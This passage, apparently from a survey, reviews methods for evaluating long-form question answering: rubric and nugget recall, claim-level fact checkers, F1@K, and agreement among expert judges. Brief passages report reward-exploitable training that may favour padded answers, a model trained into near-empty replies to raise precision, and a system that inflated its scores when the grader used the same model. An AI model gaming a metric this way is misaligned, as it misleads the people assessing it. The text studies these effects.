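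The checks don't catch B's false sentence, because none of them covers the shape of raindrops. Finding such errors requires a separate procedure that checks every claim in the answer.

### How models scored on GAMUT

The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro draft the questions and rubrics using web searches, and people revised them over several rounds. The finished rubrics average 15 checks. About 98% of the questions have at least one item that isn't a single fact: 86% have a flexible list, 49% a strict list and 17% a process. The researchers conclude that a flat list of required facts would misrepresent nearly all their questions. That is true of this set, but they designed the questions to need research and several paragraphs of explanation.

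Meta's August 2026 paper reports results for 14 models, seven of which show the range. All figures are percentages, and the last column comes from a version that names the subject in words instead of showing the photograph.

| Model | GAMUT score | Met | Partly met | Missing | Contradicted | Score without the photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 55.2 | 11.5 | 29.2 | 4.1 | 73.7 |
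| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1 | 45.3 | 13.5 | 38.6 | 2.6 | 59.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.8 | 52.1 | 11.5 | 30.5 | 5.9 | 66.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6 | 39.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 | 4.5 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4o | 34.2 | 29.7 | 12.6 | 54.3 | 3.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 13.7 | 27.3 | 10.6 | 50.7 | 11.5 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 5.1 | 14.2 | 9.2 | 68.3 | 8.3 | 17.7 |

The models lose marks mostly by leaving things out. The best one misses 29% of the checks and contradicts 4%. The penalty for contradiction still has a large effect on the scores of lower-ranked models. GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL 8B meet nearly the same share of checks, but Qwen contradicts three times as many and scores 20 points lower.

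For long-form question answering, the last column is more relevant, since a model that mistakes the dish in a photo will get its ingredients wrong too. Removing the photograph raises scores by between 6.8 points (Claude Opus 4.8) and 22.3 points (GPT-4o) and moves Opus from third place to fifth, although the paper describes the photograph's effect on scores as roughly constant across models.

The more serious doubt is about who wrote the rubrics. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted them and also came first, and Gemini models took three of the top four places. Chen and colleagues checked whether the judge favoured its own answers by scoring them again with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. The ranking was identical and every score was within 1.8 points of the original, but both judges used the same rubrics. If Gemini tends to include certain facts when it drafts a rubric, it probably includes the same facts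 when it answers the question. Human revision must have removed some of that advantage, but the paper doesn't test how much. An obvious test would be to have another company's model draft rubrics for a few hundred of the questions and score every model again.

### Finding omissions without a prepared list

People and models worked together for months to build GAMUT's lists. An evaluator with a new question and a few trustworthy documents might prefer to look for omissions directly. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of doing so. Each takes the question, the answer and a set of source texts, and calculates the share of the relevant facts in the sources that the answer covers.

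One method splits the answer and the sources into single statements, discards the irrelevant ones, and has a model decide which statements imply which others. A source statement counts as missing if nothing in the answer implies it. The number of comparisons grows quickly, because m answer statements and n source statements require 2mn + n(n − 1) of them, or 5,940 when m is 20 and n is 60.

The second method uses questions to find missing facts. A model writes questions that cover the facts in the answer and in each source, and drops the irrelevant ones. It then answers every remaining question from each text separately and compares the results. If a source yields a fact that the answer doesn't, that fact is missing from the answer. This method needs far fewer comparisons because the model only compares replies to the same question.

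The third method is a single prompt. The model gets everything at once and lists what the answer covers and what it lacks.

On 50 examples checked by hand, the single prompt's output was fully correct 88% of the time, compared with 66% for the question method and 48% for the statement comparison. But the question method's average accuracy hardly changed with the choice of model, while the single prompt's varied about five times as much. With long source texts, the single prompt sometimes failed to match facts that the source and the answer worded differently.

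The two better methods also give different scores for the same answers. The researchers had several models answer 500 ELI5 questions, using three web pages for each question. The best model covered 71% of the facts according to the question method and 83% according to the single prompt. Both methods ranked the same model first and the same one last, so the rankings are more useful than the percentages.

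All three methods assume that the sources are correct. If one of three web pages on rain described raindrops as tear-shaped, answer B would gain a point for its false sentence, and a correct answer would lose a point for leaving that claim out. Dejl and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend choosing the texts carefully.

Some researchers have used a measure that doesn't require anyone to list key points. It divides the number of true facts in an answer by a target number, K, and caps the score at 1. But with K at 4, an answer to "Why does it rain?" can get full marks for four accurate definitions without ever explaining why it rains.

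### Matching against a reference answer

Another source of key points is a reference answer that a person has already written. ROUGE-L and BERTScore compare the two texts as wholes. Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2025), in *LongRecall*, compare them fact by fact in three stages:

1. Split both answers into facts that make sense on their own, replacing "he" or "the film" with a name.
2. For each reference fact, find the few facts in the new answer that look most similar, by wording first.
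3. Ask a language model whether any of these candidates, alone or together, implies the reference fact. If none does, repeat the search by meaning instead of wording and ask again.

A reference fact that fails both rounds counts as missing. The order of the stages helps in the earlier example of "warm air rises and cools". The search by wording finds the false statement "warm air sinks and cools", which the model should reject. The search by meaning should then find "moist air expands upward, losing heat" if the answer contains it, and the model can accept that.

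The researchers give the example of a question about influential European film directors. The reference names Federico Fellini and the film *8½*, and the new answer matches this in different words by crediting "Eight and a Half" to "Il Maestro". The reference also names Ingmar Bergman. The new answer mentions Bergman's son instead, but string matching would wrongly accept the name.

The tests used three datasets. In two, the answer is a list of names with evidence, and in the third, ExpertQA, it is a paragraph on a specialist subject. For each pair of facts, each method's verdict was compared with that of a separate judge model, which had agreed closely with human majorities on a smaller sample (kappa 0.87 and 0.82). The results are F1 scores for finding the true matches.

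| Dataset | Type of answer | Word matching | One prompt for everything | LongRecall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAMPARI | List of names | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| RoMQA | List of names | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| ExpertQA | Expert paragraph | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

Names are easy here, as they were for short answers. The best method does only moderately well on the expert paragraphs, which are the closest of the three to long-form question answering.

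The single prompt did badly in this study and well in the one by Dejl and colleagues. The tasks were different, and length may explain much of the difference in results. RoMQA questions have over 100 correct answers on average, and a model that had to pair up two long lists at once often matched a reference fact with itself. The single prompt also had trouble with long source texts in the other study, which supports this explanation. It is probably reasonable for comparing a paragraph with four key points but a poor choice for comparing two reports.

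Human and model judgments also differed on what counts as the same fact. One answer correctly located the town of Pittston but left out Luzerne County, which the reference included. The human annotators counted it as a match, but the models did not. In most of the disagreements, the humans were more lenient.

LongRecall has the same weakness as any evaluation that relies on a single reference answer. A good answer that gives a different explanation from the reference, for example of what causes traffic, will seem to leave out nearly everything.

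### How a list of key points goes wrong

The most common fault in these lists is a missing point. In 2003, assessors built their lists from the programs' responses and the question writer's research. In 2025, the nuggets came from documents that the assessors had graded, and they had time to grade only those found by each group's three highest-priority entries. Facts in a document that no entrant's search program found were unlikely to reach the list, and answers got no credit for facts that weren't on it. This matters little for the entrants, who are all in much the same position, but it puts a better search program at a disadvantage if it is tested later on the same questions.

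A list can also contain the wrong points. Li and colleagues compared ten human-written nuggets about the Murchison meteorite with the closest ones from their software. Two pairs were equivalent. The other eight covered similar topics, such as the meteorite's composition and age, but with different questions. Both lists look sensible, yet a report written to satisfy one would lose marks on the other. There is also no simple rule for choosing nuggets. Keeping the 20 that appeared in the most documents produced a ranking that agreed less with the one from human lists (tau 0.54) than picking 20 at random did (0.59). Using a model trained on 19 criteria, including how well the nugget fits the reader's purpose, raised agreement to 0.73.

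These differences even out over many questions. A program's score on one topic varies a great deal with the list, but about ten topics seem to be enough for a stable ranking of programs.

The newest TREC results show how much the level of a score depends on the list. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) gives strict vital recall for seven programs that wrote reports of up to 1,024 words, all marked by a language model. For 25 of the topics, the organisers had one list written by people and another by software, so the last two rows differ only in the list used.

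| List of key points | Topics | RMIT's best program | RMIT's GLM-5 program | Median of all entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people from their own sense of the question | 17 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Written by people from documents | 25 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Written by software | 25 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

The middling entry covers half the vital points on the human list but only about a sixth on the software's, while the best program's coverage hardly drops. The software's list may therefore separate good programs from average ones more sharply, but Zendel and colleagues found that it also favoured longer answers. Within a topic, the rank correlation between an answer's length and its coverage was 0.42 on the human list and 0.72 on the software's. They point out that longer answers came from differently built programs, so length alone may not be the cause. Still, the measure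 does not penalise long answers that stay under the limit.

The human lists had a smaller fault. The assessors did not label any nugget vital for two of the 25 topics, so every program scored 0 on those topics and the highest possible average score was 0.92.

Assessors compared whole reports on the first 17 topics, and on 13 of them preferred the GLM-5 program to another RMIT program that covered more of the key points. On a question about school safety, the GLM-5 program won 13 of its 14 comparisons with other entries, although it covered a quarter of the vital points and the other RMIT program covered three quarters. Its reports were shorter and easier to read, but the researchers couldn't show that this was why assessors preferred them. A list of key points measures completeness, and readers may reasonably care more about other qualities.

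Finally, a program can be built to match the list. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called Crucible that writes its own nuggets from the documents it retrieves, keeps the 20 best, finds one sentence for each and joins the sentences into a report. It covered 58% of the human-written nuggets in a 2024 TREC task, against 51% for the strongest earlier entry. That result is fair because people wrote the list and Crucible had no access to it. Scores are less reliable when the grader's list comes from the same process. Ten of the 59 entries that Li and colleagues studied used Crucible, which ran on a Llama model. When Llama also wrote the grader's nuggets, those ten got inflated scores, and the tau between the resulting ranking and the one from human lists was 0.32. When Claude wrote the nuggets, it was 0.73. Some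 of that difference may be due to Claude writing better nuggets, but the ten entries stand apart from the rest in the researchers' plot. An evaluator who uses a model to write the list should at least choose one that no entrant has used to plan an answer.

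## Checking whether the claims are true

In extractive reading comprehension, the passage determines whether an answer is right. A long-form answer may have no such passage to check against, and it is seldom entirely right or entirely wrong. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) examined biographies written by ChatGPT. Each sentence contained about 4.4 separate facts, and 40% of sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it didn't. Evaluators therefore check claims one at a time and report the share that are supported, called factual precision.

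### Three standards of correctness

Evaluators can check whether a claim is true, whether the documents given to the program support it (groundedness), or whether the specific document cited for the claim supports it.

Suppose a program answers "Why does it rain?" from two web pages. Page 1 explains that moist air rises and cools and that its vapour condenses on tiny particles. Page 2, a poor children's page, describes falling drops as tear-shaped.

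| Sentence in the answer | Page cited | True? | Does either page support it? | Does the cited page support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moist air rises and cools. | Page 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Water vapour condenses on tiny particles. | Page 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Falling raindrops are shaped like tears. | Page 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| A raindrop takes millions of cloud droplets to form. | None | Yes | No | No |

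Three of the four sentences are true. The pages support two of the true sentences and the false one, but the cited pages support only two of the four sentences.

The right standard depends on what the answer is for. A company whose chatbot answers from its own manuals mostly wants groundedness. Someone who follows a citation needs the cited page to contain the claim. Neither standard catches mistakes in the source. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI-written research reports, where a claim can match its cited paper and still contradict the scientific consensus because the paper is outdated, disputed or chosen selectively.

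Citation support has its own precision and recall. *MAVIS* (Song, Park and Kim, 2026), a benchmark of long answers to questions about photographs, uses a judge model to score each sentence 1, 0.5 or 0 for how well its cited documents support it. Citation recall is the average over all sentences, which is 2/4 for the answer above. Citation precision checks each citation separately to find useless ones. If the sentence about water vapour cited both pages, citation recall would rise to 3/4, but that sentence's citation precision would be only 0.5 because page 2 adds no support. When models received identical documents but different instructions, the more informative answers tended to be less well grounded in the documents.

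The presence of a citation is weak evidence that a claim is true. In 2023, Min and colleagues found that PerplexityAI, which combined a language model with a search engine, attached citations to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones. Good groundedness scores don't prove that a program used its documents, since it may have learned the facts in training. Replacing the documents with random ones can test whether it did use them.

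### Splitting, searching and verifying

Most automatic checkers follow the same five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Make each claim stand alone. "They fall once the rising air can no longer hold them" becomes "Raindrops fall once the rising air can no longer hold them".
3. Drop whatever nobody could check, such as advice, opinions and jokes.
4. Look for evidence on each remaining claim, in a fixed collection or on the web.
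5. Ask a judge model whether the evidence supports the claim.

Min and colleagues first checked claims mostly by hand. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. A language model split each biography into facts, one group of annotators corrected the split, and another group checked each fact against English Wikipedia. The work cost about $4 per biography. The average share of supported facts, called the FActScore, was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI. The score excludes questions that a system declined to answer.

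They chose biographies because the facts in them are specific and Wikipedia is fairly consistent about them. The method assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Explanations meet these conditions less often than biographies do.

The researchers also automated the check with a program that found relevant Wikipedia passages and asked a judge model whether each fact was true. With ChatGPT as the judge, the estimates came within seven points of the human score for all three systems. Without the passages, ChatGPT gave InstructGPT 82.1%, compared with the human score of 42.5%, so the judge needed the evidence. Even the good estimates deserve some caution, because random verdicts also came within 7.5 points of InstructGPT's human score. That score was near 50%, and wrong verdicts in both directions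 cancelled out.

In 2024, LongFact extended the method to questions on 38 topics and introduced an automatic checker called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). The benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) describes SAFE as using GPT-3.5 and Google Search. SAFE splits text into claims with nearly the same instructions as FActScore, then rewrites vague references and deletes claims that seem irrelevant to the question.

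Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that SAFE extracted far too many claims, including "3.2 is a number" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". From a passage about Longwood House, it produced four overlapping claims: that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world.

Their own checker, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details a reader needs to identify it. The model that extracts the claims reads one sentence at a time, along with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace "he" or "the museum" with a name. VeriScore then searches Google for each claim and gives a judge model up to ten results. Three annotators compared lists of claims from the two checkers and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 comparisons.

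The number of verifiable claims varied with the kind of text, as it should. Answers to ELI5 questions averaged 1.71 per sentence, and short stories averaged 0.03. FActScore and SAFE would have included the stories' plot details among the claims to check.

### Rewarding answers that contain more

A model can score high on factual precision by writing very little. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained a small Llama model with five published methods meant to make it more accurate. The method with the highest precision on biographies, 0.374, trained the model to reply with almost nothing. Its biographies contained 0.4 supported claims on average, compared with 12 for the original model, which had a precision of 0.351.

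LongFact's solution was F1@K, which also requires an answer to contain a certain number of supported claims. If S claims are supported and U are not, then

precision = S / (S + U)

recall = S / K, capped at 1

F1@K = the harmonic mean of precision and recall

If S is 0, the score is 0. With K set to 4, the three answers about rain score as follows:

| Answer | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | Recall | F1@4 |
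|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (half an explanation) | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| B (complete, with one mistake) | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.89 |
| C (four definitions) | 4 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Answer C gets a perfect score without explaining anything, because this recall counts every supported claim, whether or not it is a key point. Answer A could also reach 1.00 by adding that snow consists of ice crystals and hail of balls or lumps of ice.

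The choice of K can change the ranking. With K at 2, answer A scores 1.00 and B stays at 0.89. LongFact based K on the answer lengths that people prefer. In the *HalluLens* summary of its results, GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 with K at 64, which suggests that its answers averaged roughly 39 supported claims.

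For each kind of question, VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in the tested models' answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, describes K as the median number of supported claims, which is a lower threshold. Either way, a model's score depends on which other models are in the test. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for the same answers. A published F1@K is therefore hard to interpret without the value of K, and scores with different values of K are not comparable.

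### How far a relevance filter helps

A filter that gives no credit for irrelevant claims would reject much of answer C, because the definitions of snow, sleet and hail don't explain why it rains. A lenient filter might keep the definition of drizzle, since drizzle is a light form of rain. C would then have one supported claim, and its F1@4 would be 0.40 if the filter simply deleted the others. A strict filter would reduce C's F1@4 to 0.

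However, a filter doesn't check whether relevant claims form an explanation. For example, an answer might read, "Rain is liquid water. It falls from clouds. It fills rivers. Heavy rain can cause floods." Every sentence is true and about rain, so the answer would probably pass the filter and score 1.00. Evaluators need a list of key points to catch this problem.

Filters can also remove relevant claims. Song and colleagues ran SAFE's extraction on five texts and found that the relevance check removed 11% of 211 claims, and that 58% of the removed claims were relevant. One question asked how the most beautifully decorated castles looked inside and whether any were especially beautiful. SAFE discarded the construction dates of a Sicilian castle that the answer gave as a beautiful example.

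Amatya and colleagues (2026) found that giving no credit for irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general questions, for every method that gave long answers. The researchers also labelled a sample of claims themselves. Where they agreed with each other, the filter for irrelevant claims was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. The answers therefore contained less padding than the drops in precision suggest.

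One of the five training methods rewards a model partly for the number of supported claims it makes. The reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in an answer, which the researchers say the model could exploit. Their figures don't show that it did. About 36% of that model's biographies contained such claims, the lowest rate among the methods that gave long answers, which ranged up to 46%. The training run was a tenth of the published length, so a longer one might have had more effect.

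The treatment of irrelevant claims also affects the score. The human version of FActScore leaves irrelevant facts in the denominator, so they count against the answer. For PerplexityAI, 64.9% of the labels were "supported", 11.1% "not supported" and 14.8% "irrelevant", which gives 64.9/90.8 = 71.5%. Deleting the irrelevant facts would have raised the score to 64.9/76.0 = 85.4%. An evaluator who wants to discourage padding should keep irrelevant facts in the denominator.

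### Giving important claims more weight

Counting every claim equally also hides serious mistakes. To measure how much, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions in a paragraph each. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer twice, once without its most important fact and once with that fact made false. For example, when the question was which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the original answer began by naming the Apache, and the false version began by naming the Sioux.

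On questions with a single definite answer, replacing that answer with a false one lowered FActScore only from 82.6% to 76.6%. The paragraphs contained about 22 claims each, so one false claim had little effect on the score.

To fix this, the researchers have a language model label each claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the question, regardless of whether it is true. They then calculate precision on the vital claims only. This vital precision fell from 72.8% to 48.7% when the key fact was false.

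Answer B has an ordinary precision of 4/5 because its sentence about tear-shaped drops is false. If the labeller treats the four steps as vital and the shape as less important, the answer's vital precision is 4/4. If someone corrected the shape but changed "rises" to "sinks", ordinary precision would still be 4/5, but vital precision would fall to 3/4.

The method works less well on open-ended questions, which are closer to long-form question answering. When the researchers falsified the key fact, vital precision fell only from 82.7% to 75.4%, hardly more than FActScore fell. A biography has no single most important fact, so the model labelled 11 or 12 claims as vital, and one error made little difference to the score.

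Wanner and colleagues also tried a cruder measure, which flags an answer if any vital claim is unsupported. On the single-answer questions, it flagged 90% of falsified answers but also 45% of ordinary ones. Some ordinary answers must have been wrong, so not all of these flags were false alarms, but the measure is too sensitive to grade individual answers.

None of these precision measures detects a missing fact. Vital precision was 72.2% for the answers with the key fact removed, almost the same as for the originals. Answer C might have no vital claims, which would leave nothing to flag and make its vital precision 0/0. Vital recall, from the nugget method, covers that case.

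### Splitting, context and order

The score also depends on where the splitter divides the text. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran several checkers on the same set of long responses. On average, SAFE extracted 94 claims per response, VeriScore extracted 34, and FaStFact, a newer and faster checker, extracted 17.

If each sentence counts as one claim, Answer B has five claims and a precision of 0.80. A splitter like SAFE's might divide its first four sentences into eleven claims, such as that the vapour condenses on particles and that the particles are tiny. The false sentence about shape is still one claim, so precision rises to 11/12, or 0.92, without any change to the answer. Answer A benefits even more, because its two sentences become six claims and, with K still at 4, its F1@4 rises from 0.67 to 1.00. Setting K from the same splitter's counts limits this effect, but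 it doesn't help when the splitter is inconsistent. Amatya and colleagues ran the same responses through VeriScore twice and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

ElementCheck leaves most sentences whole. A model lists the people, things and dates in a sentence and links those that the sentence connects. If everything is closely linked, the checker verifies the sentence as a unit. If the links form a long chain or separate groups, it checks each link and searches again for evidence on the doubtful ones.

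| Checker | Claims or sentences checked per response | Share of sentences with a verdict | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 94.0 | 96.4% | 53.5% |
| VeriScore | 33.6 | 73.5% | 64.5% |
| VeriFastScore | 28.3 | 87.9% | 58.4% |
| FaStFact | 17.3 | 44.1% | 59.1% |
| ElementCheck | 17.5 | 80.9% | 64.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a checker's accuracy on supported sentences and its accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing gets 50%. All the checkers here used the small model GPT-4o mini except *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster successor to VeriScore. ElementCheck's advantage over VeriScore comes mostly from reaching a verdict on more sentences. On the 2,468 sentences that both of them and FaStFact covered, VeriScore's balanced accuracy was 74.4% and ElementCheck's was 73.8%. ElementCheck did better only when the checkers also had to distinguish false sentences from undecided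 ones (57.1% against 51.8%). ElementCheck therefore does much less splitting with about the same accuracy, but the results don't show that splitting was the main source of error.

A claim can also become ambiguous when it is taken out of its paragraph. FActScore extracted "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. This claim can be checked against Flaherty's Wikipedia page, but it is useless as a web search because it doesn't name him. VeriScore avoids most such cases by using neighbouring sentences as context when it extracts a claim. Song and colleagues re-examined 15 claims that annotators couldn't settle and found that two were too vague to check, including one about an unnamed group of archaeologists who had found some Roman weapons on a summer afternoon.

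The words that connect facts cause more trouble, because explanations depend on them. One of VeriScore's claims was that a 1968 karate championship solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker can confirm both facts without confirming that the victory solidified the reputation. Claims from ELI5 answers averaged 12 words, compared with 7 in the FActScore biographies, partly because such links are hard to cut.

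If the splitter removes the links between claims, a misleading answer can pass. Answer D reverses cause and effect at every step, but deleting each "because" leaves four true claims and an F1@4 of 1.00. Min and colleagues acknowledged that their method doesn't suit text containing implicit deception. Checkers that verified single facts did no better than guessing on Zheng, Lapata and Pan's shuffled stories. One fix, when it can be written in advance, is an explicit check on the order of steps, like those Chen and colleagues built into GAMUT.

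### When the evidence is missing

A checker can usually tell when it has found support for a claim, but it is much harder to tell whether a claim without support is false. In the VeriScore study, annotators read the search results for 320 claims. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and left 42% undecided. One undecided claim was that Japanese people saw stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. This is plausible, but no search result mentioned it. VeriScore counts undecided claims as unsupported, so its precision depends partly on how well the web covers a subject.

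Amatya and colleagues estimated the resulting error by having two of their team label 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, their labels matched 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. The original Llama model's biographies had about 28 claims each, and VeriScore accepted 12 of them. If the same error rate applied, people would accept five or six of the 16 rejected claims. The labels are imperfect, though, since the two researchers agreed on 78% of the claims (kappa 0.50), which is lower than VeriScore's agreement with their consensus.

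The choice of evidence changes the score more than most differences between models do. When the researchers checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the training methods changed. Earlier, *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a Wikipedia search in SAFE and reported very little effect, with correlations of 0.93 for the number of supported claims and 0.82 for the number of unsupported ones. The two results are compatible because a search of all of Wikipedia finds more evidence than a single article contains, and a correlation can be high even if every score drops by the same amount.

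More search results don't necessarily help. In one of the ElementCheck experiments, the checker caught 16% of the unsupported sentences with ten search results and 11% with twenty. Using passages from full web pages instead of snippets lowered the figure to 9%. The researchers suspect that the extra text distracted the judge. A second, more specific search on the parts of a sentence that were still undecided raised the share of unsupported sentences caught to 52%, but the checker then accepted 89% of the supported sentences instead of 95%.

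Wan, Tan and colleagues, in *FaStFact*, instead blame snippets for much of the trouble, because a line from a search page is often too little to settle a claim. *EAVer* (2026) aims to reduce searching with an AI agent that groups related claims, searches only when it is unsure, and keeps the evidence it finds for later claims. Both ideas seem sensible, but the best way to search probably depends on the claims. A date is likely to appear in a snippet, while checking the conclusion of a scientific paper may require reading several pages.

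### When the experts are wrong

Every accuracy figure for a checker depends on someone's judgement of which claims are true. Huang and colleagues tested how reliable that judgement is when the claims are difficult. They recruited PhD-level specialists, who proposed research questions in areas where they had published. AI programs wrote reports on those questions, and each specialist checked claims from the reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests that the researchers already knew to be true or false. They made most of these by inserting a realistic error into a genuine sentence, for instance by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification.

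The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, although part of their pay depended on their accuracy. About four in five of those claims were unsupported, so someone who rejected everything would have scored around 80%. The specialists must have accepted many unsupported claims, perhaps because a fluent sentence in a familiar field looks right.

The researchers then had an AI agent check the same claims and, wherever it disagreed with the current label, give its verdict with evidence. The specialist decided whose reasoning was better. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after the first round of this auditing, 85.3% after a second with a stronger agent, and 90.9% after a third. On 13.3% of the hidden claims, the specialists kept a right answer when the agent was wrong, and on 2.8% the agent misled them. Most of the specialists' time went into the original labelling,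 and the three audits together took about a third.

The finished benchmark contains 621 test claims, on which the researchers compared several checkers running on GPT-4.1:

| Checker | Accuracy | Share of supported claims it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% |
| GPT-Researcher, a general research agent | 69.1% | 98.9% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% |

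About 60% of the test claims are supported, so a program that accepted everything would beat both SAFE and VeriScore. Those two checkers mostly erred by rejecting true claims, because the evidence for a statement about research is often spread over a whole paper. GPT-Researcher had the opposite fault and accepted nearly everything that seemed related to its sources.

DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checker, reads the whole report for context, finds and summarises relevant documents, and then asks follow-up questions about details that the summaries omit. It costs $1.16 per claim, so checking a report with hundreds of claims can cost hundreds of dollars. Checking ten related claims at a time cuts the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowers accuracy to 76.3%. The full version reaches 87.2% with GPT-5.

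Some of DeepFact-Eval's lead may come from how the researchers labeled the benchmark. DeepFact-Eval was the agent in the second and third audits, so the benchmark includes some labels that it proposed and the experts accepted. The researchers acknowledge that repeated audits can tune a benchmark to the tendencies of the programs involved.

On two older datasets, DeepFact-Eval agreed with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, which contains scientific claims, and 82.0% of those in Factcheck-Bench, which contains claims from chatbot answers. When the researchers re-examined the disagreements, they concluded that many of the labels were wrong and raised the estimates to 94.7% and 93.0%. Re-examining only the disagreements can only raise a score, because it skips the cases where the checker and the label made the same mistake. The true figures probably lie between the original and revised estimates.

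## Who judges, and how far judges agree

SQuAD annotators mostly disagreed about where an answer span should end, and seldom about the answer itself. People comparing two paragraph-length answers can agree about every fact in both and still prefer different ones, because one person cares most about accuracy and another about clarity. An evaluator who wants an overall verdict on long answers therefore has to choose who judges them and decide how to treat disagreements.

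### Experts in seven fields

Xu and colleagues recruited their experts on the freelancing site Upwork. Each expert had at least a bachelor's degree in the field and had worked in it. Thirty-five candidates took a paid trial, and 13 met the standard and wanted to continue. Each of the seven fields had 20 questions, and each question had a pair of answers. Every expert judged all 20 pairs in their field, giving 260 judgements of 140 pairs. Experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, chose the better answer, recorded whether the choice was difficult, and wrote a paragraph of reasons. The judgements cost $845.

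The questions came from Reddit in the second half of 2021, after the training data of the model under test, a version of GPT-3, had ended. In 75 pairs, a popular human answer competed with GPT-3's answer. In the other 65, it competed with a less popular human answer. Experts chose the more popular human answer 62% of the time, so votes are only a rough guide to what a specialist thinks. They also chose GPT-3's answer over the popular human one 62% of the time, but this varied greatly by field:

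| Field | Experts | Chose GPT-3's answer over the human one | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3 | 53% | 0.52 |
| Physics | 2 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Chemistry | 1 | 50% | – |
| Economics | 2 | 90% | 0.40 |
| Law | 1 | 90% | – |
| Technology | 1 | 60% | – |
| History | 3 | 24% | 0.65 |

A kappa of 0.50 between two physicists means they chose the same answer for about 15 of the 20 pairs, when they would have matched on about 10 by guessing. With so few pairs, changing one choice would move that kappa by about 0.1. The published figures imply that the experts were unanimous on about 57 of the 80 pairs that more than one of them judged.

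The judges' written reasons explain some of their disagreements. One question asked how a loudspeaker can vibrate at several frequencies at once, and one answer compared sound to colliding ocean waves. One physicist rejected that answer because ocean waves move up and down while sound waves move back and forth. The other chose it because the comparison made the idea easier to understand. Both understood the answer but weighed its accuracy and clarity differently.

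Experts can prefer the same answer for different reasons, which a tally of preferences would still show as full agreement. For example, two biologists chose the same explanation of how sperm come to carry an X or a Y chromosome. One thought the two answers were almost identical and liked the chosen answer's clearer example. The other thought the rejected answer lacked detail and failed to distinguish men from women.

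### What experts notice and crowdworkers miss

Most earlier studies had asked crowdworkers to compare long answers, including the study of WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web and wrote answers with references. Xu and colleagues compared the qualities mentioned in 50 written explanations from their experts and 50 from WebGPT's crowdworkers. Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 explanations and crowdworkers in 20. Completeness was the deciding factor in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the crowdworkers'. The two groups cited ease of understanding as the deciding factor equally often. Crowdworkers were much more likely to decide on conciseness or on how specific an answer was, which people can judge without knowing the subject.

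Some of the experts' objections would be hard for an outsider to make. One expert faulted an answer about blood clots for suggesting that blood thinners dissolve them. Another preferred the answer on why men go bald on top that gave both hormonal and environmental causes, but pointed out that neither of the two answers mentioned genes. WebGPT's crowdworkers could only check a claim against the documents the system had found. One marked an answer down because its sources didn't support a claim about the strength of chemical bonds, a judgement of groundedness rather than truth.

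The two groups are harder to compare than these figures suggest because they judged different questions and different systems. The experts also wrote longer explanations, averaging 174 words to the crowdworkers' 46, so they had more room to mention everything. But length can't explain why crowdworkers decided more often on conciseness, and Krishna and colleagues' volunteers had also struggled to judge technical answers.

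### Automatic measures against human choices

Xu and colleagues then tested 12 automatic measures on 3,478 human choices, from their own experts and from two earlier studies. A measure was right if it gave the higher score to the answer the person chose. On the expert pairs, ROUGE was right 58% of the time and BERTScore 57%. The best measure, a version of GPT-3 that the researchers had trained on thousands of WebGPT preferences, was right 69% of the time. Choosing the longer answer was right 68% of the time, and two experts agreed 80% of the time.

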